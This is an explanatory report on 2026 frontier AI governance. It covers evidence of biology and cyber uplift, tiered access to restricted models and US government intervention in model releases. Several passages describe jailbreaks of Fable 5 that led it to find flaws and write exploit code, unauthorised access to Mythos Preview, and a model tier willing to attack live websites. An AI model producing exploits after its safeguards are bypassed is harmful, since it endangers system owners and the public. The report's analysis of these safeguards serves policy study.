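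AI helped much more with work on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. Laboratory work requires practical skills that written advice does not easily teach, and participants in both groups of Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

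A result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer models may make fewer of those mistakes, though they may not improve anyone's manual skill. People could also learn to get more out of the models they have, since Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. Only a new trial could measure the effect of these changes. Trials are slow, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended.

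The trial cannot rule out a 2.6-fold increase, which would be meaningful help to novices, so it does not show that developers were wrong to add biology safeguards as a precaution in 2025.

### Who can check the evidence

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising it. The security expert Bruce Schneier dismissed the claims about Mythos as marketing hype, citing AISLE's research. But he advises AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, and AISLE's product looks better if Mythos looks ordinary. Security agencies may gain money and powers if people take a threat seriously. A developer about to release a model, however, has an incentive to play down the danger.

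This is a reason to give extra weight to findings that hurt the people who report them, though it doesn't show that anyone was dishonest. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that two flaws accounted for nearly all its browser successes, and Fort published the false alarms on repaired code.

Outsiders can check some claims much more easily than others. Fort published his transcripts, and anyone can repeat his tests on the open-weight models. Nobody can repeat a test of Mythos without Anthropic's permission, so sceptics have mostly tested other models and argued about how those differ from Mythos. Epoch AI had to rely on published scores and reports from partners Anthropic had chosen. Mozilla made checking a little easier by publishing a sample of its flaw reports, which it normally keeps private for several months after a fix.

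Third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a developer's models for capabilities or safeguards, can do more. In December Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency, MI6, urged developers to open their laboratories and technology to testing, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. But evaluators can test only what they receive, and AISI's first results for Mythos Preview understated the performance of the version that partners had. Evaluators' usefulness therefore depends on the rules for their access.

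Secret evidence can also support a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, although its models had been improving faster than before. Its most direct evidence was interviews in which staff credited the advances to human researchers. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but everyone else has to trust its judgement.

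### Who should bear the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. In a criminal trial that side is the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, because patients would be harmed if the company were wrong. Advocates of openness tend to follow the trial model and ask for proof that an AI model is dangerous before it is restricted, while advocates of restriction tend to ask for proof that it is safe before it is released, as with a medicine.

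The cost of each possible mistake can help decide between them. Let C be the cost of restricting a model that turns out to be safe, and L the harm that a restriction would have prevented if the model turns out to be dangerous. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, restriction has the lower expected cost when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If restricting a safe model and releasing a dangerous one would be equally harmful, restriction is justified only when the model is more likely to be dangerous than safe. If releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as harmful, a probability of danger above 10% is enough. If it would be 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1%. Restricting a model to prevent a catastrophe therefore requires less proof than restricting one to prevent ordinary fraud.

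Both costs depend on how easily a decision can be reversed. L is smaller for a hosted model than for published weights, because the developer can withdraw a hosted model at the first sign of misuse. C is lower for a short restriction than for a long one. Suppose a restriction costs $10 million a week and would prevent $540 million of harm if the model is dangerous. A six-week delay is then justified if the probability of danger is at least 10%. If the restriction lasts a year and the extra time prevents no further harm, the required probability rises to about 49%. On this reasoning, a developer may start a restriction on fairly weak evidence but needs better evidence to extend it.

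When L is enormous, as in the earlier pandemic example, the required probability falls almost to zero, so a rumour could justify a ban. No developer could prove that its model will not contribute to a catastrophe. A fair rule would therefore also require some concrete evidence, such as a test that could have come out the other way and that compares the model with tools people already have. Anthropic's browser test meets this standard because Opus 4.6 mostly failed at the same work.

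However much evidence is required, whoever controls access to a model should have to produce it, because outsiders cannot show that a model is harmless without being able to use it. A developer that withholds a model should show why, and one that plans to publish powerful weights should test them first, while it can still change its mind. A government that orders a restriction because of secret intelligence should have to produce that intelligence. If the details would help attackers, third-party evaluators could examine them in private. Small developers might not be able to afford testing, which would give large companies another advantage, so there is a good case for public bodies like AISI to do it for them.

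By these standards, the evidence in April was strong enough for Anthropic to delay a general release of Mythos while defenders made repairs. It was too uncertain, especially on finding flaws, to support an indefinite restriction. The evidence on biology is weaker, but the possible harm is far greater and nobody can undo a pandemic. Safeguards that block a narrow set of biology requests barely affect most users, so they need only modest evidence. Withholding a whole model would also deprive users of its help with everything else, and Hong's trial is not nearly enough to justify that.

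## How companies choose who may use a restricted model

When a developer delays a general release so that defenders can repair their software, it has to decide which defenders get the model in the meantime. Developers have been working out how to restrict access since 2019, but most of their current rules date from 2026.

### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it published the weights of only a small version (124 million parameters). It published larger versions over the following months and, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, released the full model (1.5 billion parameters) in November. Staging the release gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse, but everyone got each version at once, and OpenAI could not take it back.

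OpenAI kept the weights of its GPT-3 model private and admitted customers from a waiting list. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, described this approach in a 2022 paper, *Structured Access*. The term means hosting a model so that the developer can control how people use it. Shevlane's aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while preserving access to safe uses.

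Under tiered access, a company also judges the user, because a request to a dual-use model often does not reveal its purpose. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code".

### How tiered access works

The developer first tests the model against a threshold, which it usually sets itself. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-5.4 "high" for cyber capability under its own safety framework. Outside bodies may test the model too. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

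The developer then decides what each tier of users can do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows responses to similar requests at three access tiers. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write working attack code for a published flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the code and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. That version refused to run the attack against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, agreed to do so.

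A developer can fill the tiers by picking organisations itself or by inviting applications and vetting them. The organisations it admits must accept terms, which usually include secure logins and a ban on passing the model to customers. OpenAI also requires customers in its biology programme to report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

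After Anthropic vets and admits security users, it keeps records of what they do, and people review the requests that automated systems flag. However, it does not keep data from some organisations that use the models, which leaves it with less to review. If it sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. It can also widen access as its safeguards improve.

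### Picking partners and vetting applicants

Anthropic chose its first partners itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, listed eleven, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and told volunteer maintainers they could apply through a separate scheme.

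On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The potential harm from an attack shows how important an organisation is, not how trustworthy it is, but the new partners also had to meet security requirements before they got the model.

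OpenAI preferred to take applications. It had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and a week after Glasswing began, it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

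OpenAI still makes the decisions. The programme is now part of a product called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An identity check is fairly objective, but that last factor is a matter of opinion and favours applicants who already have influence. Only Red users get relaxed safeguards on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and individuals cannot apply for Red.

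Anthropic has moved in the other direction. On 6 October it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, with photo identification and a description of their work. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security. The top tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. An independent researcher can therefore get relaxed safeguards on Anthropic's latest Mythos model, but needs a special exception to get them on OpenAI's latest models.

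Both companies have been more cautious with biology. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, and at first offered it only to approved business customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions: the research must have a clear public benefit, the organisation must have controls against misuse, and only approved staff on secure systems may use the model. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, laboratories at American universities have a separate route to access, while those elsewhere need a business agreement with the company.

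With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic restricted access by type of request as well as by user. Anyone could use Fable 5, but if its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the classifiers caught most requests about biology and chemistry, so people working in those fields were affected far more than most users. When Anthropic later offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places, it told biologists and chemists that they would still be limited to Opus models. By then it had enrolled the first participants in a separate programme, set up with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos-class models.

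The companies have published more about how to get in than about what happens to people they turn away.

| Programme | Main published criteria | What a refused user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October | Software whose failure could harm very many people; security requirements | No procedure published |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Verified identity, defensive work and secure accounts; more evidence for higher tiers | Apply again after seven days |
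| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | Identity, risk, intended use, benefit to wider security | Nothing specific published |
| GPT-Rosalind | Public benefit, controls against misuse, secure systems | Follow the decision notice or ask customer support |
| Fable 5 | Open to all; classifiers judge each request | Use the older model's answer |

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might be refused access. For example, its main business might not be defence, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm its identity. Its customers might be mostly military, intelligence or police agencies, or it might work in a country whose government could force it to hand over access. The list helps applicants guess why they were refused, but Anthropic does not promise to tell them the reason.

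Neither company mentions an independent appeal. Reapplying helps an applicant who left out a certificate, but it helps much less if the company wrongly judged the applicant to be a risk, because the same company will judge the new application.

### What the first partners found and fixed

By 22 May the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for a large share of websites, found 400 of them. Several partners reported finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

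Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them, at least in open-source software. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by the model's own estimate it found 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

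According to a count by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, only about 10% of the discovered flaws had been disclosed by September, and under 1% had been fixed. Such percentages depend heavily on which flaws are counted. The 75 repairs in May were 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, but only about 1% of the possible serious flaws that Mythos had flagged. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. Even so, the model was finding flaws far faster than people could repair them.

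Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a list of partners, but Bloomberg News reported that several unauthorised users gained access on the day the company announced it. Choosing users carefully achieves little if other people can get in anyway, although a few intruders are much less dangerous than a general release.

### The case for a head start

Anthropic justifies choosing a few users mainly by saying that this gives defenders a head start. The company calls this head start "a window of time" in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

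How long the window lasts depends on rival developers. In June Anthropic expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That estimate may have been too optimistic, since GPT-5.5 was already on general release and had matched an early version of Mythos Preview on one of AISI's simulated networks. But ordinary users could get GPT-5.5 only with safeguards, so the partners probably still had some advantage over most attackers.

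The slow pace of repairs supports keeping the list of users short, because thousands more people searching for flaws would mostly have added to a backlog that maintainers were already struggling to clear. It also means that a developer should favour applicants who can make repairs quickly, and should pay for repairs where nobody else will.

Giving a few organisations a head start is also easier to defend when other people share the benefit. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, every user who installs the update is safer, including staff at organisations that Anthropic turned away. A bank that repairs its own payment system mainly helps itself and its customers. This argument therefore supports early access for makers of widely used software much more strongly than for large companies that only use it.

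### Whether size and connections stand in for trust

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It adds that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of Glasswing's launch partners, sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Two others, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and compete with firms that were not launch partners.

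None of this proves favouritism, since these companies make or protect software that much of the world relies on, and an independent panel would probably have chosen most of them. But a company that favoured its business partners could have produced much the same list. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know who else asked for access and why Anthropic turned them down. Anthropic has not published this information.

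An organisation's size is some guide to how much it needs a restricted model, because an attack on a large organisation usually harms more people, but it is a poor guide to trustworthiness. A large company has more employees who might misuse the model or lose control of an account, but it can also afford staff to watch for misuse, and it has a reputation and assets to lose if something goes wrong. A small organisation can offer some of the same reassurance if it accepts close monitoring and a narrow set of permitted tasks.

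Published criteria reduce the advantage of being well connected, though they can still favour wealthier companies. A company's in-house testing team can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier if the company has a recognised security certificate or has run a programme for at least a year that pays outsiders who report flaws. Both cost money. A specialist testing firm can instead show that it was recently credited in public for discovering a flaw, which is better evidence of skill and good conduct. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also has a route for smaller testing firms, which need two certified testers and an example of recent work.

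Early partners keep an advantage under the new rules. Glasswing members moved into the top tier without fresh approval for current models, while a newcomer must show that it is authorised to test critical systems and that the middle tier is not enough for its work. If connections influenced the first list, their effect will last until Anthropic reviews those members by the standard it applies to newcomers.

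Developers can also avoid much of the problem by giving people a model's results instead of the model. Since August, Anthropic has let some business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. These customers never instruct the model themselves, so they have little chance to use it against someone else. An organisation needs much less vetting for this than for direct access.

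### A volunteer maintainer and a large bank

Suppose a developer has one place left in its programme and two applicants. One is a volunteer who maintains free file-compression software that runs on 100 million people's devices. The other is a bank with five million customers and a large security team.

The bank has a better case than the volunteer for using the model itself, because the bank's code is private and nobody outside can search it for flaws without the bank's help. The volunteer seems to have the greater need, since a flaw in the compression software would endanger 20 times as many people, probably including the bank's customers. But the volunteer's code is public, so the developer could scan it and send the volunteer the findings.

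The bank can fix more of the flaws the model finds, which counts in favour of giving it access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would find 20 serious flaws in the compression software and 200 in the bank's systems. The volunteer has time to fix a quarter of them, while the bank would fix 90%. If we multiply the number of flaws fixed by the number of people each repair protects, the volunteer's total is 500 million (5 × 100 million) and the bank's is 900 million (180 × 5 million). If the developer paid engineers to help the volunteer fix 90% as well, the volunteer's total would rise to 1.8 billion, twice the bank's. This measure is crude, because an attacker may need only one of the flaws that remain. But it shows that the volunteer's shortage of time is a reason to provide help rather than to put the bank's software first.

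The risk of misuse is harder to compare. The bank can check its employees' backgrounds, control their devices and record what they do, but many more people there could abuse their access. The volunteer has a public record of work, though this can mislead. In 2024 a programmer discovered that someone calling themselves Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils after spending about two years earning its maintainer's trust. The model's developer should therefore verify the identity and monitor the use of both the volunteer and the bank's staff. Neither applicant needs to use the model to attack other people's systems, so the developer need not allow this.

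The developer should probably give the last place to the bank for defensive work on the bank's own code, scan the compression software itself, and pay for help with the repairs. If it will not pay for that help, it should at least send its findings to the volunteer at a manageable pace, starting with the most dangerous.

In practice, the two applicants would not compete for one place. Under Anthropic's current rules, both could apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, and since October it has offered free scans to qualifying open-source projects. But nobody checks the scan reports before they go out, so an overworked maintainer has to check them. At OpenAI, the volunteer could apply only for Blue, while the bank could apply for Red and get relaxed safeguards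 on the newest models. The bank could use them to look for flaws in its copy of the compression software, but it would still depend on the volunteer to fix the version everyone else uses.

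## How the United States government came to control releases

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. By the end of that month, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had restricted the launch of one of its own at the White House's request. Both happened within weeks of an executive order that describes government review as voluntary.

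### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Government testing of new models was already common. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had let a Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

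President Trump's order of 2 June gave the main decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency. Under Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, the process has four steps:

1. Agencies develop the classified cyber tests and choose a threshold.
2. The NSA director decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a covered frontier model. Developers can ask for this decision while they are still building the model.
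3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Section 3 ends with the disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licences, permits or clearance for new models.

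The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not to the public. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) interprets the order as envisaging a narrow release to those partners next, instead of an immediate public one. The order doesn't limit how long this stage lasts or define a trusted partner. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could, in principle, stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely.

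The disclaimer covers only Section 3, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The order therefore creates no licensing system, but it does not stop an agency from using an existing power, such as export control, to block a model. Under another clause, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

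An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. Tillipman writes that one concern was that voluntary review could become licensing. Twelve days later Trump signed a version with the shorter period and the disclaimer, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

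### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. On 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials, according to PBS. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 that afternoon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

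The directive barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic responded by suspending the models for everyone. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and says AI companies now need to consider whether to check nationality themselves.

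On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations (about 100, according to Quartz, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides have given very unequal accounts of the flaw. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. After lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had left the government by then, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable recklessly.

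Officials had reason to worry. Fable and Mythos share a base, so only Fable's safeguards keep Mythos's ability to attack computer systems from the public. If researchers could get past those safeguards once, someone else might get further.

In its detailed reply, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the technique got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. (Its statement of 12 June had mentioned only that Fable identified minor, known flaws.) Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

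Anthropic says it had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, a jailbreak can get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says this is what Amazon found. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily people can turn them into attacks, and how easily people can find them.

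If Anthropic's tests are right, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero, and the government had no good reason to suspend Fable while leaving GPT-5.5 on sale. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the claim that CAISI's researchers consider its safeguards extraordinarily strong also comes from Anthropic. Officials may have had other evidence that they did not share. Anthropic still added a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

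### The uncertain legal basis

Commerce probably banned foreigners because the powers it had available came from export control law, which is mainly about foreign countries and foreign nationals. Such a ban is an odd response to a jailbreak, because it could bar a French hospital without affecting an American criminal who used the same technique. The ban applied to everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

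Anthropic reported that the government had cited "national security authorities", which does not identify a statute, but the letter that ended the controls is more informative. In it, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, including for "deemed" exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. This would explain how the directive could apply to foreign employees in Anthropic's offices.

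It is less clear that letting a foreigner use a hosted model exports anything, since the user receives only answers, not the model's weights. The government could argue that the answers themselves contain dangerous technical knowledge, but that argument is much stronger for an answer about attacking a power grid than for a recipe, and the directive covered both. Anthropic complied, and Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the courts had little chance to settle the question.

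The concessions Anthropic made to get the models back are clearer. According to DW, Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic announced it would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered much of this anyway. But it made these commitments public on the day the government lifted the controls, a month before agencies were due to finish the voluntary framework.

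### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was off, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability, and that they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

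OpenAI's own tests gave some support to that comparison. The company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. The model found flaws in Chrome and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI judged that it had not reached the "Critical" threshold.

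OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to around 20 companies. It wrote that it had told the government they were participating, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time.

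OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and argued that such a process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others. Altman publicly called the limited launch bad news. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

The restrictions divided Trump's supporters. On 13 June Sacks had criticised Anthropic for releasing too much. By the end of the month he was warning that limits on access to the best American models could undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that at least 100 executives, security experts and academics also wrote to the administration with concerns about its actions.

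### Who chose the users in July

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the claim to two people familiar with the matter. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, companies would need the government's agreement before bringing partners into a launch. This requirement would affect Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

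A White House official denied that the administration approves AI releases, saying that companies work with it voluntarily and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz.

The denial does not fit what happened to Mythos 5. Anthropic needed the government's approval before it could restore the model to American organisations on 26 June, and then had to coordinate with officials over the rest of its partners. The denial could be literally true for GPT-5.6, since the executive order did not require OpenAI to get permission before launching it. The CNBC report concerned future releases and relied on unnamed sources. The executive order does provide for a clearinghouse, but its purpose is to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. If officials also used it to choose who could use a model, they went beyond what the order assigned to it.

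Businesses evidently thought the government's choice mattered. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

### Whether companies could really refuse

Whether a choice is voluntary depends both on whether the law compels it and on what the person asking will do if the answer is no. No law compelled OpenAI, so it acted voluntarily in the legal sense, as it has said itself. But the law doesn't compel a shopkeeper to pay a gang for protection either, and few people would call that payment voluntary.

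In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the directive against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every later model. When OpenAI received its request, it must have known that the government had shut down a rival's product less than two weeks earlier. Conner concludes that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system, in which companies wait for permission that no law requires. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

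Some evidence does not fit this argument well. Conner describes an administration that punishes companies for not complying with its requests, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch and does not mention refusing any request in its public account. OpenAI had also been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the directive, according to the source who spoke to Axios, so OpenAI might have accepted a staged launch even if Fable had stayed on sale.

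Still, a sanction can frighten other companies whatever the reason for it. Suppose a food inspector closes a restaurant, and two weeks later asks the one next door to serve only guests the inspector has approved. If the inspector closes restaurants only for having rats, an owner without rats can safely refuse. But if refusing might also get a restaurant closed, the request is effectively an order. An owner who has never seen the rules and cannot appeal has to assume that refusing could lead to closure.

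OpenAI was in roughly that owner's position. The testing framework did not exist yet, and Anthropic had received a letter without specifics. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch and its clearance, whereas Fable was suspended for 19 days. Suppose a day of suspension harms a company three times as much as a day of delay, because it cuts off customers who already depend on the model. Agreeing to wait is then the less harmful choice if refusal carries more than a 21% chance of suspension (12 ÷ (3 × 19)). The request was therefore probably coercive in effect, even if no official meant it as a threat.

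It is harder to say whether two cases amount to a licensing system. Both happened before agencies had finished the framework, and OpenAI said it was helping to develop a repeatable process for later models. Conner's description would be right if companies routinely kept waiting for clearance, but not if a company could refuse a request and launch without consequences. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is closer to the truth because the August framework is unpublished.

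### Why companies might want the arrangement

A Just Security analysis that predates the directive offers a different explanation for the companies' cooperation. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use "chokepoint effect" for the power a state gains when it controls others' access to a crucial point in a network, such as a payment system. The analysis applies this idea to how Trump governs, with control of such points letting the White House reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Access to frontier models could become another chokepoint.

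On this view, the leading developers are more partners in the arrangement than victims of it. They have invested heavily and want protection from competitors. If they help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, they can keep control of the market with the government's authority behind them. Their consent may be genuine, in which case it is smaller developers and would-be users who have a complaint.

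The early reactions fit this account. Altman said that the order "gets the balance right", and an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would press for mandatory testing of advanced systems. The events of late June fit it less well, because Anthropic lost its main new product for nearly three weeks and OpenAI had to delay a launch. Companies can resent such disruptions, however, and still welcome the arrangement in general. Anthropic has also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, although Just Security suggests that large firms may gain more from influencing officials than from a comprehensive law.

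Tillipman points to a less dramatic source of pressure, the government's role as a very large customer. An agency can require companies to participate in the testing framework before they bid for a contract, or give participants' bids a higher score. She expects the higher score to matter more at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a requirement. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance, soon became a practical necessity for selling those services to agencies, and later became law.

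Trump had already moved partly in this direction. Days after the order, he issued a memorandum that told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. The memorandum also covers subcontractors, so a developer that never deals with an agency directly could lose business from customers that do.

Any customer may choose its suppliers, so a preference for tested models is not coercive in itself, and the government has a good reason to want tested models on its own networks. The preference becomes harder to defend when agencies use it to control what a company sells to everyone else, because contracts then give agencies a power over releases that the order, by its own terms, does not create.

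### The government's case

Officials can fairly say that security threats may require action before legislation can pass. Fable had been on public release for three days when they learned of the jailbreak. If the jailbreak had given criminals Mythos's full abilities, even a week's delay for hearings could have been disastrous. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch the model off in an evening and later switch it back on. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to act against a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A State Department representative told Combs that protecting critical technologies is compatible with American dominance in technology.

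Urgency is a good defence of a short suspension, but a weaker defence of an order that gave the company no specifics, because officials need only a few minutes to describe a flaw to the engineers who have to fix it. Urgency also does less to justify the restriction on GPT-5.6, because the White House had previewed that model before launch and had time to tell OpenAI which test it had to pass.

The administration also argues that companies remain free. They do keep some freedom, since they can lobby, negotiate, complain in public and go to court. The cut from 90 days to 30 shows that lobbying can work. Anthropic sued in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, and by late June a court had temporarily blocked the measures against it. But a company whose model is offline loses money every day a case lasts, and it may need the same officials' goodwill for its next launch.

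### Later changes and proposals in Congress

On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to the finished framework, according to Fortune (2026). *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats called the administration's AI governance "unpredictable" the same day. The September accord did not create a legal duty to submit models for testing.

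Congress could replace these arrangements with a statute. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that if the framework stays voluntary, major developers could decline to take part and their models would escape review. It listed a bill that would require testing of certain models before release, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, and a draft of a broader Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. By August, members of Congress had also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner considers early attempts at the problem.

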